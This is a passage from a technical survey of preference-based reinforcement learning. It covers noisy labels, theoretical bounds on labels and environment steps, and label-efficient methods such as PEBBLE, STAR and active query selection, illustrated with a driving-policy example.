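SARA has an advantage only when 20% or more of the labels are wrong. With the original labels, it can do much worse than other methods. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, it scored 80, while a method that trains the policy directly on preferences scored 108. The researchers therefore don't recommend SARA as a replacement for Bradley-Terry models when the labels are good.

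*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a large set of possible reward functions and uses each batch of labels to eliminate some of them. If the method eliminated every function that disagreed with any label, a single wrong label would permanently remove the true reward, so it allows for a certain number of wrong labels in each batch. In a batch of ten with an allowance of two, a reward function survives if it agrees with at least eight labels.

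The allowance must be well above the average number of wrong labels per batch. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong at random and the method allows two wrong labels in a batch of ten. A batch will then contain three or more wrong labels 32% of the time, and the method has only about a 2% chance of keeping the true reward through ten batches. A larger allowance is safer, but each batch then eliminates fewer reward functions, so people have to label more. Xie and colleagues report that the method clearly beat existing ones on simulated robot tasks with high error rates, and matched or beat them when all the labels were correct.

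### When mistakes follow a pattern

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly over all pairs. People confuse clips that look alike and miss details that the camera barely shows. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when errors depend on the clips. They used synthetic labellers on the same six tasks as RIME, with 10% to 40% of labels wrong and five runs for each setting. Their main kinds of error were:

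- **Similarity:** the labeller makes more mistakes on clips that resemble each other, either in the raw measurements or in a compressed version produced by a network.
- **Magnitude:** mistakes depend on how much the clips differ in some physical quantity, such as the robot's joint torques.
- **Margin:** the labeller gets exactly those pairs wrong that the current reward model finds hardest to separate.
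- **Hybrid:** mistakes concentrate on pairs that are close calls for the reward model and also score highly for similarity or magnitude.

The earlier arithmetic can fail when labelling mistakes are concentrated on close pairs, which are called margin errors. With 20% random flips, a true preference of 60% appears as 56%, so most labels still favour the right answer and collecting more will help. If all the mistakes fall on the closest fifth of the pairs, the labels there are always wrong, and extra labels only make the model more confident in the wrong answer. RIME's filter misses these mistakes because the model gives both answers about a 50% chance, so neither is surprising.

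On the three locomotion tasks, patterned errors hurt RIME more than the same share of random flips in 65 of 96 comparisons. These comparisons include a kind of error that the researchers designed specifically to get past its filter. The results for making a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run, with 30% of labels wrong, show how much the pattern matters:

| Kind of error | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
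| Random | 473 | 466 |
| Similarity | 381 | 399 |
| Magnitude | 440 | 307 |
| Margin | 182 | 322 |
| Similarity and margin | 295 | 514 |

PEBBLE did much better than RIME on the last two kinds, even though it has no filter. At 40%, RIME's scores for them fell to almost zero, while PEBBLE scored 188 and 280.

In Li and colleagues' results, RIME, which is noise-robust, had a higher average than PEBBLE, which has no filter, in 93 of the 132 settings with patterned errors across all six tasks. PEBBLE won the other 39, including 18 of the 28 on the cheetah. As a comparison of these two methods, the results don't support the paper's statement that methods without a filter can outperform a noise-robust one in the majority of settings. The paper also reports that RIME failed to come first among four methods 94% of the time on the cheetah, 63% on the walking robot and 56% on the four-legged robot.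 Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did better than that on two of the three tasks.

RIME was the only noise-robust method they tested, and its results don't always replicate. On the walking robot with 30% of the labels flipped at random, it scored 363 in their experiment, about half of the 741 that Cheng and colleagues had reported. PEBBLE scored 535.

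Some patterns of labelling error do less harm than random flips. Li and colleagues also used a small vision-language model to judge pictures for the task of balancing a pole on a cart. It got 46% of the labels wrong, mostly on pictures that looked nearly the same, and the policy reached a return of −201. With the same share of random flips, the return was −2,237. But errors on similar-looking clips can also do more harm than random flips. On the hammering task, a 10% rate of such errors cut RIME's score to 1,378, compared with 4,058 for random flips.

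Knowing the pattern of errors helps a lot. For similarity errors on the walking robot, removing the most similar pairs from training, in proportion to the known error rate, consistently worked better than RIME alone. Keeping only the less similar half of the pairs, which doesn't require knowing the error rate, still helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. In practice, a developer would first have to find out what kind of pair people get wrong, and none of these experiments measured that in human labellers.

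### Choosing a method

For the driving policy, the developer should therefore check how the mistakes are distributed before choosing a remedy. The repeated pairs already show which answers changed. The developer can sort those answers by predicted reward gap, how similar the clips look and labeller without any further human time, though with 18 changed answers only a strong pattern will be visible.

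If the flip rate is around 10% or lower, assuming a modest flip rate in training and labelling some new pairs should be enough. If it is 20% to 30% and the mistakes have no visible pattern, a filter such as RIME is worth trying, and so is SARA if the policy learns from fixed recordings. If the mistakes cluster on recognisable pairs, such as clips where a van hides the cyclist, a better camera angle or a "can't tell" button deals with the cause. The developer can also leave those pairs out of training.

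Whichever robust method the developer chooses, it is easy to compare with an ordinary reward model fitted to the same labels. The developer can set aside about 100 pairs, have someone check their labels slowly and carefully, and see which model predicts the checked labels better. The set should include close calls, because RIME did worst on those. If the robust model doesn't predict the labels better, the ordinary one is the safer choice.

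## How many labels and environment steps theory requires

The label counts above come from experiments, so they show what was enough for the robots tested. Theorists derive formulas for how many labels and environment steps are enough for any task of a given size. These formulas give numbers far too high to plan with, but they show which properties of a task require more labels and which require only more steps.

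### What the guarantees promise

Theorists call a near-optimal policy ε-optimal, where ε is the permitted gap in expected return. Labels and environments both involve chance, so no method can promise an ε-optimal policy every time. Theorists settle for a high probability, such as 95%. They describe the size of a task with four numbers:

- **S** is the number of states, the different situations the system can be in.
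- **A** is the number of actions it can choose from.
- **H** is the horizon, the number of steps in one attempt at the task.
- **d** is the number of features in the reward, such as speed or the distance to the car in front.

Labels and environment steps have separate bounds because steps show how the environment responds to actions, while labels show what people want. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) counts the two separately because comparisons are usually harder to obtain than exploration steps.

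### An algorithm that works backwards

Xu and colleagues' main algorithm, PEPS, starts with the last decision of the task and works back to the first. For each state, it does the following:

1. The software sets an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 for everything else. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns how to get there, which takes steps but no labels.
2. On arrival, the system takes one action and follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. On its next arrival, it takes a different action.
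3. A person says which of the two recordings is better. A dueling bandit algorithm, which finds the best of several options from noisy comparisons, uses the answers to decide which actions to try next and which one to keep.

The guarantee depends on how people answer. Suppose they always prefer the attempt that earned more. Xu and colleagues point out that a policy earning 1 on a tenth of its attempts and 0 on the rest would then lose 90% of its comparisons with a policy that always earns 0.01, even though its average is ten times as high. Policies can also beat each other in a circle, as in this example from their proof:

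| Policy | Return | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 on 20% of attempts, otherwise 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Y | Always 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Z | 0.5 on 60% of attempts, otherwise 0 | 0.30 |

Y beats X 80% of the time, Z beats Y 60% of the time, and X beats Z 52% of the time. More comparisons wouldn't reveal that Z has the highest average.

Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the policy with the higher expected return wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to its lead in expected return. Their main bound also assumes that, for any three policies, the best policy's margin over the worst is at least as large as either the best's margin over the middle one or the middle one's margin over the worst, and no larger than the sum of those two margins.

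All of this holds if the probability of preferring one attempt over another rises linearly with the difference in their returns. The Bradley-Terry model approximately meets this condition when returns stay between 0 and 1. In a deterministic environment, people only need to pick the better attempt with some fixed probability above one half.

### A task with 20 states

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

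comparisons ≈ H·S²·A / ε²

steps ≈ H²·S²·A / ε² + S⁴·A·H³ / ε

For a task with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per attempt and ε = 0.1, the number of comparisons is 10 × 400 × 4 / 0.01, or 1.6 million. Labelling them would take one person about 1,800 hours at 4 seconds each. The two terms for environment steps are 16 million and 6.4 billion. Together they amount to about 20 years of experience at ten steps a second, nearly all of it from the second term, which covers learning to reach every state.

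The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the returns. Xu and colleagues scale rewards so that the best expected return is at most 1, so ε = 0.1 means a tenth of the full range. If each of the ten steps could earn up to 1, a gap of 0.1 would be a hundredth of the range, and the same formulas would give 160 million comparisons and about 66 billion steps.

The paper also has a version of PEPS that needs fewer comparisons but more steps, and a simpler algorithm for simulators that can start in any state. It also gives lower bounds, which no algorithm can beat on the hardest tasks. For the 20-state task, again without constants and logarithms, they give:

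| | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEPS, version with fewer steps | 1.6 million | 6.4 billion |
| PEPS, version with fewer comparisons | 0.8 million | 8.0 billion |
| Simulator that can start in any state | 0.8 million | 8 million |
| Lower bound | 8,000 | 80,000 |

The simulator result is the most useful one for the driving developer. If the simulator can place the car at any junction in any traffic, the policy doesn't have to learn how to get there. This requires 99.9% fewer environment steps than the second version of PEPS and the same number of comparisons.

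### Why the bound is not a forecast

Christiano and colleagues used 700 labels per task to train simulated robots, whose continuous joint angles give them far more than 20 states. This is compatible with the worst-case bound, which has to cover every task of a given size, including tasks where nothing learned in one state helps in another. In driving, by contrast, a policy that learns to brake for a red car has learned most of what it needs to brake for a blue one.

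The upper bounds may also be loose even for the worst case. In the table, the first version of PEPS needs 200 times as many comparisons and 80,000 times as many steps as the lower bound. The true requirement could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

Xu and colleagues' experiments used far less data than their bounds require. In one, the system crossed a 4-by-4 grid by moving right or down, and some squares carried a reward. The formulas give about 307,000 comparisons and 285 million steps for a task of this size at ε = 0.1. The experiment allowed at most 120 attempts, enough for 60 comparisons and 720 steps. When the synthetic labeller was almost perfectly consistent, PEPS nearly always found the best path. With a noisier labeller, the results varied a lot.

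The bounds' growth rates are more informative than their totals. Halving ε quadruples the number of comparisons required. Doubling the number of states also quadruples the comparisons, but in the 20-state example it multiplies the environment steps by about 16.

A formula that counts states isn't useful for the driving policy, which receives 259 numbers at every step. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10⁷⁸ states.

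### Exploring first and asking later

In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) derive a label requirement that doesn't depend on the number of states. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so people's answers only have to determine the weights. Their algorithm, REGIME, first explores without labels until it has a good enough model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses the model to choose pairs of policies that differ in ways earlier pairs haven't covered. For example, if the earlier pairs differed mainly in speed, the next pair might differ in how much distance the car keeps.

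The system records one attempt by each policy in a pair, and only then do people label the recordings. The software fits the weights with the Bradley-Terry formula and looks for the policy with the highest learned reward. The main terms of the bounds are

labels ≈ κ²·d² / ε²

pairs of attempts ≈ (S²·A·d + κ²·d²) / ε²

where κ depends on how large the total reward of an attempt can be. The number of states affects only the second formula. An earlier algorithm, which Zhan and colleagues use for comparison, asks for a label on every pair of attempts, so its label count includes the S²·A·d term as well. With 20 states, 4 actions, 5 features and total rewards up to 1, it needs about 13 times as many labels as REGIME. With 40 states, it needs about 50 times as many.

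This helps when a robot has hard dynamics but a simple goal. A legged robot on loose gravel may need a lot of practice because the stones shift underfoot, but its goal might need only three features: moving forward, staying upright and not stumbling. According to the bound, replacing concrete with gravel adds steps but no labels, while going from three features to six quadruples the labels. Laying a dinner table could be the reverse, since the movements are fairly simple but people care about many details.

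Someone has to supply the right features, though. Otherwise, each combination of state and action needs its own feature, so the 20-state task has 80 features instead of 5 and requires 256 times as many labels. The short formulas also omit the horizon, and the full label bound grows with at least the fifth power of the horizon.

When people label everything after exploration, they don't have to wait between rounds, and the same recordings can be used for several goals. This only works if the exploration covers everything that matters to the reward, which the early clips in the 2017 Pong experiment did not.

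The factor κ is 1 divided by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest possible difference in reward, and it can be very large. κ² is about 26 if total rewards reach at most 1, about 22,600 if they reach 5, and about 485 million if they reach 10. When one attempt is far better than another, nearly everyone prefers it, so the labels give little information about how much better it is. An attempt whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons and one whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8%, so telling these differences apart takes many labels.

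Zhan and colleagues reduce this factor by asking people to compare two actions in the same state. The bound then depends on how much reward a single wrong action can lose, which is usually much less than the total reward because a good driver can recover from most small errors. But the labeller has to judge each action by what would happen if the car drove perfectly afterwards. Abdelkareem and colleagues note that such questions are demanding because people need to know the long-term outcome. For the driving policy, the two actions would also differ only in a tenth of a second of steering and acceleration.

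### Turning preferences back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that learning from preferences need not take more environment steps than learning from numerical rewards, even though a single preference contains less information than a numerical reward. They do this by placing an interface between the labellers and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

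The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the learning algorithm needs the reward for some behaviour, the interface checks whether these functions all give it roughly the same reward. If they do, it returns that reward without asking anyone. If they don't, people compare the behaviour repeatedly with one fixed reference recording, and the interface converts the share of wins into a reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, winning 73% of the comparisons means the behaviour's reward is 1 higher than the reference's. The interface then removes the reward functions that fit the new result badly.

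The learning algorithm takes as many steps as it would with a real reward, and the number of labels depends on how complicated the reward is. The result for tasks with a limited number of states has people compare single steps. It requires

attempts ≈ H³·S·A / ε²

comparisons ≈ H²·S²·A² / (α²·ε²)

where α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Each step can earn up to 1 here, so for the 20-state task ε = 1 is a tenth of the largest possible return. The formulas then give 80,000 attempts, or 800,000 steps, and with α at about 0.2 they give 16 million comparisons. That is 8,000 times fewer steps than the first version of PEPS needs, but ten times as many comparisons, each about a single step. The finding that preferences cost little more than rewards is therefore mostly about steps.

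The result also requires the true reward to be among the functions the software searches, and the learning algorithm to tolerate small errors in the rewards it receives. The software must be given the curve that links reward differences to answers, and the curve can't be flat anywhere in the relevant range. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the curve is unknown, even when there are only two candidates for it. It can also be impossible to identify when people always choose the attempt with more reward, as in the lane-changing gamble discussed earlier.

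The repeated comparisons are the least realistic requirement. In the 20-state example, people would have to compare the same two recordings hundreds of thousands of times and give independent answers. One person's answers would not be independent because they would remember the pair, and using many people would introduce differences in taste. Wang and colleagues also describe a method in which people are asked only once about each new attempt. Its label bound grows more slowly with the complexity of the reward, but depends on the complexity of the dynamics as well.

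They also consider preferences that no reward function can explain, such as circular ones. For these, they look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Such a policy may have to choose at random between several kinds of behaviour. Among policies X, Y and Z above, the solution is to use X 24% of the time, Y 5% and Z 71%. Its average return is about 0.26, lower than the 0.30 from always using Z, so winning comparisons and maximising expected return can be different goals.

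### One answer for a whole attempt

A person who compares two full attempts gives one answer about all the steps together. Whether this is much worse than having a reward at every step depends on the task and the available recordings. For policies trained on fixed recordings, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) finds that having only the total reward of each attempt is not inherently a disadvantage if the recordings cover the relevant behaviour well enough. The paper also extends the analysis to preferences.

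In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for policies that collect their own experience. Their result assumes bounded coverability, which roughly means that one mixture of situations can represent what every policy under consideration would encounter. The number of attempts needed then grows roughly as H³/ε², about H times the number for a comparable algorithm that is given every reward. A version for Bradley-Terry preferences has the same dependence on H and ε.

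Without that condition, learning from total rewards can require exponentially more data. Chen and colleagues prove this with a two-step task in which the system already knows the effect of every action. The first action picks a direction in d-dimensional space, and one secret direction is the best. The first step's reward rises as the choice gets closer to the secret direction. The second step's reward falls by the same amount, so the two cancel, except for a small bonus for matching the secret direction exactly.

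A learner that sees both rewards can use them to move towards the secret direction, and needs on the order of d²/ε² attempts. If it sees only the total, every miss gives the same result, so it has to try the directions one by one. Comparisons don't help, because the preference between two misses is random. With d = 100, the proof's construction allows more than 600 million directions, whereas d²/ε² is 1 million at ε = 0.1.

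The driving policy could face a mild version of this problem. Accelerating towards a red light gains a few metres, but the wait at the light cancels the gain. A labeller who compares whole journeys sees both cars cross the junction at the same time and learns nothing about the acceleration. Shorter clips would show the acceleration, although a two-second clip that ends before the light might make it look like progress.

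This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, in which the number of labels depends on how complicated the reward is for the behaviour that people compare. In the two-step task, the total reward is complicated even though the reward for each step is simple.

The amount of data needed can also grow exponentially when an attempt counts as a success only if every step is correct. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a lower bound of order 2ᴴ for learning such a task, with H steps, from fixed recordings with one result per attempt. For example, suppose each step has one right and one wrong action, and the recorded system chose at random. Only one recording in 2ᴴ then shows a success, or about one in a million for 20 steps, and the failures don't show which step went wrong.

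A rule that rejects any clip containing an unsafe moment has the same all-or-nothing form. Its labels are much easier to learn from when most of the driving is safe, because failures are then rare and often have a single cause. Learning would be easier still if the labeller marked the unsafe moment.

Chen and colleagues also show that fitting a reward model first and then optimising it can fail, even on a tiny task. Suppose there are two steps, and only the second has a meaningful choice:

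| | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Wrong reward model | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the policy takes action 2, both rows give a total of 0.39, so the data can't rule out the wrong model. Action 2 also looks better under that model, so a policy based on it never tries action 1, which would give 0.40. The loss is only 0.01, but more attempts won't remove it. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the reward model and the estimates of future return together, preferring optimistic combinations that still fit the data. In ordinary RLHF, a simpler precaution is to keep some clips of behaviour that the current policy wouldn't choose.

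### What the bounds leave out

None of these guarantees applies directly to the neural networks used in practice. PEPS needs a table of states, and REGIME needs known features. Chen and colleagues allow much more general functions, but they give no efficient way to solve the optimisation problem in their main algorithm. They also assume that the candidate functions include a close approximation of the truth, which is hard to check for a network. Training can stop at a poor solution even when the labels contain enough information for a better one.

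The bounds also assume that labelling errors are random, and random errors only increase the number of labels needed. If every labeller misses the cyclists hidden behind vans, the policy can satisfy the guarantee and still drive dangerously, because it is near-optimal for a reward that ignores those cyclists.

Finally, label bounds count every comparison as one label, however long it takes. A method that needs 1,000 labels at 12 seconds each has a better label bound than one that needs 2,000 at 4 seconds each, but it takes 50% more human time. Methods that pick the most informative pairs may have the same problem if those pairs are close calls that people take longer to judge.

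## Spending fewer labels and environment steps

The theoretical bounds count labels and environment steps separately, and practical methods can reduce either. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated robots for a million steps, which would take about 28 hours of driving at the driving policy's ten steps per second.

Exploration before labelling begins takes a small share of the environment steps. An untrained policy might drive every car straight off the road, so a labeller comparing two clips would have no reason to prefer either. Many methods, including RIME, therefore start by rewarding the policy for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) used 9,000 steps, equivalent to 15 minutes of driving, for this exploration before its crowd experiment.

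The policy spends most of the remaining environment steps learning to score well under the current reward model. Each new batch of labels changes that model, so the policy has to relearn which actions earn high reward. The labellers' next clips also come from this driving, so a policy that learns slowly gives them little new to compare.

### Why labels age

Old labels can stop being useful as the policy changes, even though they are still correct. Suppose the first 200 labels mostly compare cars that stay on the road with cars that leave it. The reward model learns to give higher scores to cars that stay on the road. After another 50,000 steps, every car stays on the road, and the clips differ mainly in how closely each car follows the one in front. None of the 200 labels covers following distance, so the model's scores for it are unreliable. If those scores happen to favour short gaps, the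 policy learns to follow too closely.

Collecting labels throughout training prevents this. To decide when to collect more, the developer can test the current reward model on each new batch of labels before training on it. If the model predicted 80% of the previous batch correctly but only 60% of this one, the policy has probably moved beyond the behaviour that the earlier labels cover. Part of the drop may also come from clips becoming harder to tell apart.

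In the standard settings that Bai and colleagues used, the software can request labels every 5,000 steps. Over a million steps, this would split 1,000 labels into 200 sessions of five, which a program could handle but would be impractical for a person. For the driving policy, ten sessions of 100 labels would be more practical, and each session would take 7 to 12 minutes. About half the sessions could fall in the first 200,000 steps, when behaviour changes fastest, with one or two near the end to cover the final driving style. This schedule is a rule of thumb, not a measured optimum.

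### Reusing old experience

The 2017 robots learned with policy gradient methods, which use the policy's latest behaviour and then discard it. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, keeps past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. It also begins with the kind of exploration described above. Many later methods build on it, including STAR.

The rewards stored with old steps go out of date when the reward model changes. Suppose the first reward model scored a step of close following at +0.2, and new labels lower this to −0.5. If the buffer kept the old score, the policy would learn from a mixture of old and new rewards. PEBBLE therefore rescores the whole buffer whenever the reward model changes. The stored observations and actions are still correct, so rescoring takes computing time but no new labels or environment steps.

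Metcalf and colleagues also tested a version of the 2017 method, but left it out of their experiments with camera images because it did so poorly. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescoring, because PEBBLE also uses a different learning algorithm. Reusing steps doesn't make up for a shortage of labels. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE achieved 56% to 86% of the reference score with 500 synthetic labels, but 21% to 38% with 50.

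### Learning how the body moves

Fifty labels on pairs of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 steps. The policy's other steps are unlabelled, so they don't show what people want, but they do show what each action leads to. Metcalf and colleagues use these steps to prepare the reward model before each round of questions.

One network turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to use that list to predict a similar list for the next observation. Actions with similar results therefore tend to get similar numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so a label about one action also affects the scores of other actions with similar results. If a labeller prefers a car that brakes gently behind a lorry, the reward model can also raise its score for easing off the accelerator a little earlier.

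The researchers trained the prediction in two ways. One trains the network to match the description of the next observation, and the other trains it to pick the right description out of several. The scores below are averages over ten runs. They compare each policy's return throughout training with that of a policy trained on the true reward, so they reflect how quickly a policy learns as well as how well it performs at the end.

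| | Walking robot | Four-legged robot | Running cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, 500 labels | 74% | 56% | 86% |
| PEBBLE, 50 labels | 21% | 38% | 35% |
| Matching, 50 labels | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Picking, 50 labels | 62% | 31% | 70% |

According to the paper, its method does as well with 50 labels as existing methods did with 500. That is true for the four-legged robot with one version of the method, nearly true for the walking robot, and not true for the cheetah. The abstract also reports 83% for the method on the four-legged robot, but in the results that figure is for a competing method, MRN.

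The improvement seems to come from learning about movement. When the researchers replaced the prediction task with one based on altered camera images, the walking robot scored 5.6% with 50 labels, compared with 5.5% for plain PEBBLE.

The gains were much smaller on simulated robot arm tasks. On the button-pressing task, the picking version scored 49% with 2,500 labels, while PEBBLE scored 37% with 2,500 and 66% with 10,000. The matching version failed altogether. Observations of the arm change so little from one step to the next that the network could make perfect predictions by giving every observation the same numbers.

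The tests varied the number of labels but not the number of environment steps. A developer may be able to stop training sooner if the policy learns faster, but the table doesn't show how much sooner.

### Holding back the reward model and the policy

With only 100 labels, a reward model can fit every label and still be wrong about most other behaviour. Policy training then makes the error worse, because it favours actions with high predicted returns, including those whose returns are overestimated. Bai and colleagues add a restraint to both reward learning and policy training.

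They use label smoothing, a weak remedy for wrong labels, to keep the reward model from becoming overconfident about correct ones. With the usual weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the gap in predicted reward between two clips stops growing at ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. Stronger smoothing worked better with few labels, and weaker smoothing with many.

The restraint on the policy discourages actions that the robot has not tried. Suppose three actions are all truly worth 5, but the software estimates them at 4, 5 and 7. Ordinary learning uses the highest estimate, 7, to judge the steps that led there, so the error spreads. If the replay buffer contains only the first two actions, a second, more cautious estimate ignores the third and uses 5. The method pulls the policy towards the actions that this cautious estimate favours. The drawback is that the policy also becomes less likely to choose a good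 action that the robot has never tried.

On the cheetah task, STAR's predictions of future reward were 7% too high, compared with 25% and 32% for two rivals. Removing the restraints lowered performance on all three tasks that the researchers checked:

| | Running cheetah, 100 labels (score) | Opening a window, 100 labels (success) | Sweeping an object into a hole, 4,000 labels (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
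| Both restraints | 714 | 65% | 81% |
| Only the reward model | 580 | 41% | 51% |
| Only the policy | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| Neither | 492 | 10% | 42% |

Across six tasks with 100 to 4,000 synthetic labels each, STAR averaged 94% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward. MRN, the next-best method, averaged 70%, and PEBBLE averaged 53%. All the methods used the same number of labels, so these results don't show whether STAR could match the other methods with fewer.

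There is less evidence on environment steps. On one task, in which a small robot vehicle builds a strip of blocks, STAR exceeded PEBBLE's average performance with 30% of the samples. The other tasks have no comparable figure.

### Using labels only to pick the task

Pretraining takes the idea of learning movement first much further. The method that Yang and colleagues tested on the pen task learns a family of policies from recordings that have no labels or rewards. Preference labels are then needed only to choose one of those policies.

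The software learns two functions. The first, B, turns a situation into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred. The second, F, describes which situations the policy will reach after an action. A further list of numbers, z, stands for the task, and when pretraining works well

reward of a situation = B(situation) · z

expected return of an action = F(situation, action, z) · z

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Once z is known, the software can compare actions immediately, without training a policy from the beginning.

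Suppose B had only two numbers, roughly speed and smoothness. A fast clip averages (0.8, 0.1) and a smooth one (0.3, 0.7). A label preferring the smooth clip pushes z in the direction of the difference, (−0.5, 0.6), so speed counts for less and smoothness for more. z is in effect a very small reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, though Yang and colleagues describe the method as doing without one. Because B stays fixed, the search for z can't get stuck in a poor solution, as training a large network can.

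Pretraining can't cover every task, though, so the full method also adjusts B, F and the policy while searching for z. On four tasks with a simulated walking robot and 2,000 synthetic labels per task, the full method averaged 763 out of 1,000, compared with 533 for searching for z alone and 254 for the best competing method that learned from preferences.

When the researchers then cut the number of labels from 2,000 to 200, the average score on four tasks with a four-legged robot fell by only about 10%. At 4 seconds a label, this would reduce labelling time from 2 hours 13 minutes to 13 minutes, if people's labels worked as well as the synthetic ones.

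The method takes no new environment steps because it learns entirely from recordings. Somebody still has to make the recordings, but the same recordings and pretraining can serve several tasks. For the driving policy, a developer could pretrain on existing traffic recordings and then collect a few hundred labels for each driving style.

Labels can't make up for behaviour missing from the recordings. In one navigation task, a simulated point had to reach the bottom right corner, which rarely appeared in the recordings. The full method scored 6 out of 1,000 there, compared with 927 for the top left corner.

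### Other ways to use fixed recordings

Learning from recordings doesn't require this kind of pretraining. A developer can label some pairs, fit an ordinary reward model, score all the recorded steps and train a policy on them. Bai and colleagues tested STAR in this way with human labels from an earlier project. Its annotator knew the tasks and watched 3-second clips. Each set of recordings had between 100 and 1,000 labelled pairs:

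| | Four-legged robot in mazes | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 59 | 92 | 77 |
| Best rival with the same labels | 56 | 89 | 79 |
| Simple reward model | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| IQL, trained on the true reward | 59 | 84 | 79 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 29.7% over the state of the art on the maze and walking tasks, but the improvement over the best competing method in the table is only 3% to 5%. The more useful result is that up to 1,000 human labels were enough to match IQL, a standard algorithm that learns from fixed recordings and was given the true reward.

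Some of this success may come from the recordings, as it may have in the pen task. This is less likely in the mazes, because the simple reward model did badly there.

Software can also create extra clips. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on the recordings to predict what happens after each action, then uses it to generate new pairs of imagined behaviour. The reward model labels these pairs. The software keeps a label only when several reward models are confident and agree, since a wrong label would reinforce the mistake that produced it. The paper reports performance comparable to a baseline's while using fewer human labels and no new environment steps. The filter can't catch a mistake that all the reward models share, such as a preference for tailgating.

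### Choosing the questions

A developer who can afford 60 labels would like to spend them on the most informative pairs. Software usually looks for these by comparing several reward models that all fit the existing labels. It can rank the pairs in three ways, illustrated here with two groups of models:

| Chance that A is better, according to each group | Average | Do the models pick different winners? | Expected information |
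|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 51% | 51% | No | 0 bits |
| 51% and 49% | 50% | Yes | Almost 0 bits |
| 95% and 5% | 50% | Yes | 0.71 bits |

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, depends only on the average, so it rates all three pairs almost equally. Disagreement about the winner can't tell the last two apart. Expected information is

uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of each model's prediction

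A prediction of 50% has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a prediction of 95% or 5% has 0.29 bits, so the difference for the last pair is 0.71 bits. The models make confident, opposite predictions for that pair, so an answer will rule some of them out. For the other two pairs, all the predictions are close to 50%, so an answer does very little to distinguish between the models.

This is one reason choosing pairs by disagreement can do worse than choosing them at random. It can use up the label budget on nearly equal pairs, which people also find hard to judge. It can also favour odd behaviour that is no longer relevant to the policy, such as a car spinning on the grass. Random pairs at least resemble the driving that the reward model will score.

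Zhou and Biyik compared all three rankings. Their own method represents uncertainty without training several separate networks. A small reward network has several thousand weights, but the method lets them vary only along 200 directions, derived from how the weights change during training on eight labelled pairs. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a technique engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the most likely position along each direction and the uncertainty of that position. The software can draw any number of plausible reward models from this estimate.

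The method was about five times as fast as training five separate networks, and it predicted the synthetic labels better. Choosing questions by expected information instead of at random barely helped it. Its score, which measured how well it predicted test labels over the course of learning, rose by 0.01, which could easily be chance. The same change clearly helped the five separate networks, raising their score by 0.12, but they still did worse than the new method.

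The new method did no better when it chose questions by disagreement or entropy than when it chose them at random. Disagreement did especially badly on one pen task and one large maze. Metcalf and colleagues had used disagreement because they found it reliably led to the best policies. The two findings don't directly conflict, because the studies tested different things. Metcalf and colleagues chose questions from a buffer of the policy's behaviour that grew during training and evaluated the resulting policies, while Zhou and Biyik chose from fixed recordings and evaluated predictions.

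Better predictions also didn't clearly improve the controllers. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all five methods performed similarly. Choosing which questions to ask didn't help with the real crowd labels mentioned earlier, either.

For the driving policy, a cautious plan is to pick half of the pairs at random and half by expected information. The developer needs a representative sample anyway to estimate the flip rate and test the reward model, and the random half provides it.

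### Which savings hold with people

The largest label savings all come from synthetic labellers:

| Method | Labels | Environment steps | Task | Result | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 50 instead of 500 | 9,000 to explore, then normal training | Walking robot | 21% of reference score, down from 74% | Synthetic |
| Metcalf and colleagues | 50 | As for PEBBLE | Walking robot | 62–66% of reference score | Synthetic |
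| Bai and colleagues | 100 | 1 million | Running cheetah | 714, or 492 without the restraints | Synthetic |
| Bai and colleagues | 50 per behaviour | Not reported | Four new behaviours | Learned, but not scored | Human |
| Bai and colleagues | 100–1,000 | No new steps | Mazes, walking, robot arm | Close to or above IQL with the true reward | Human |
| Yang and colleagues | 200 instead of 2,000 | No new steps | Four-legged robot | Score about 10% lower | Synthetic |
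| Yang and colleagues | Existing human labels | No new steps | Pressing a button | 71% success, best rival 70% | Human |
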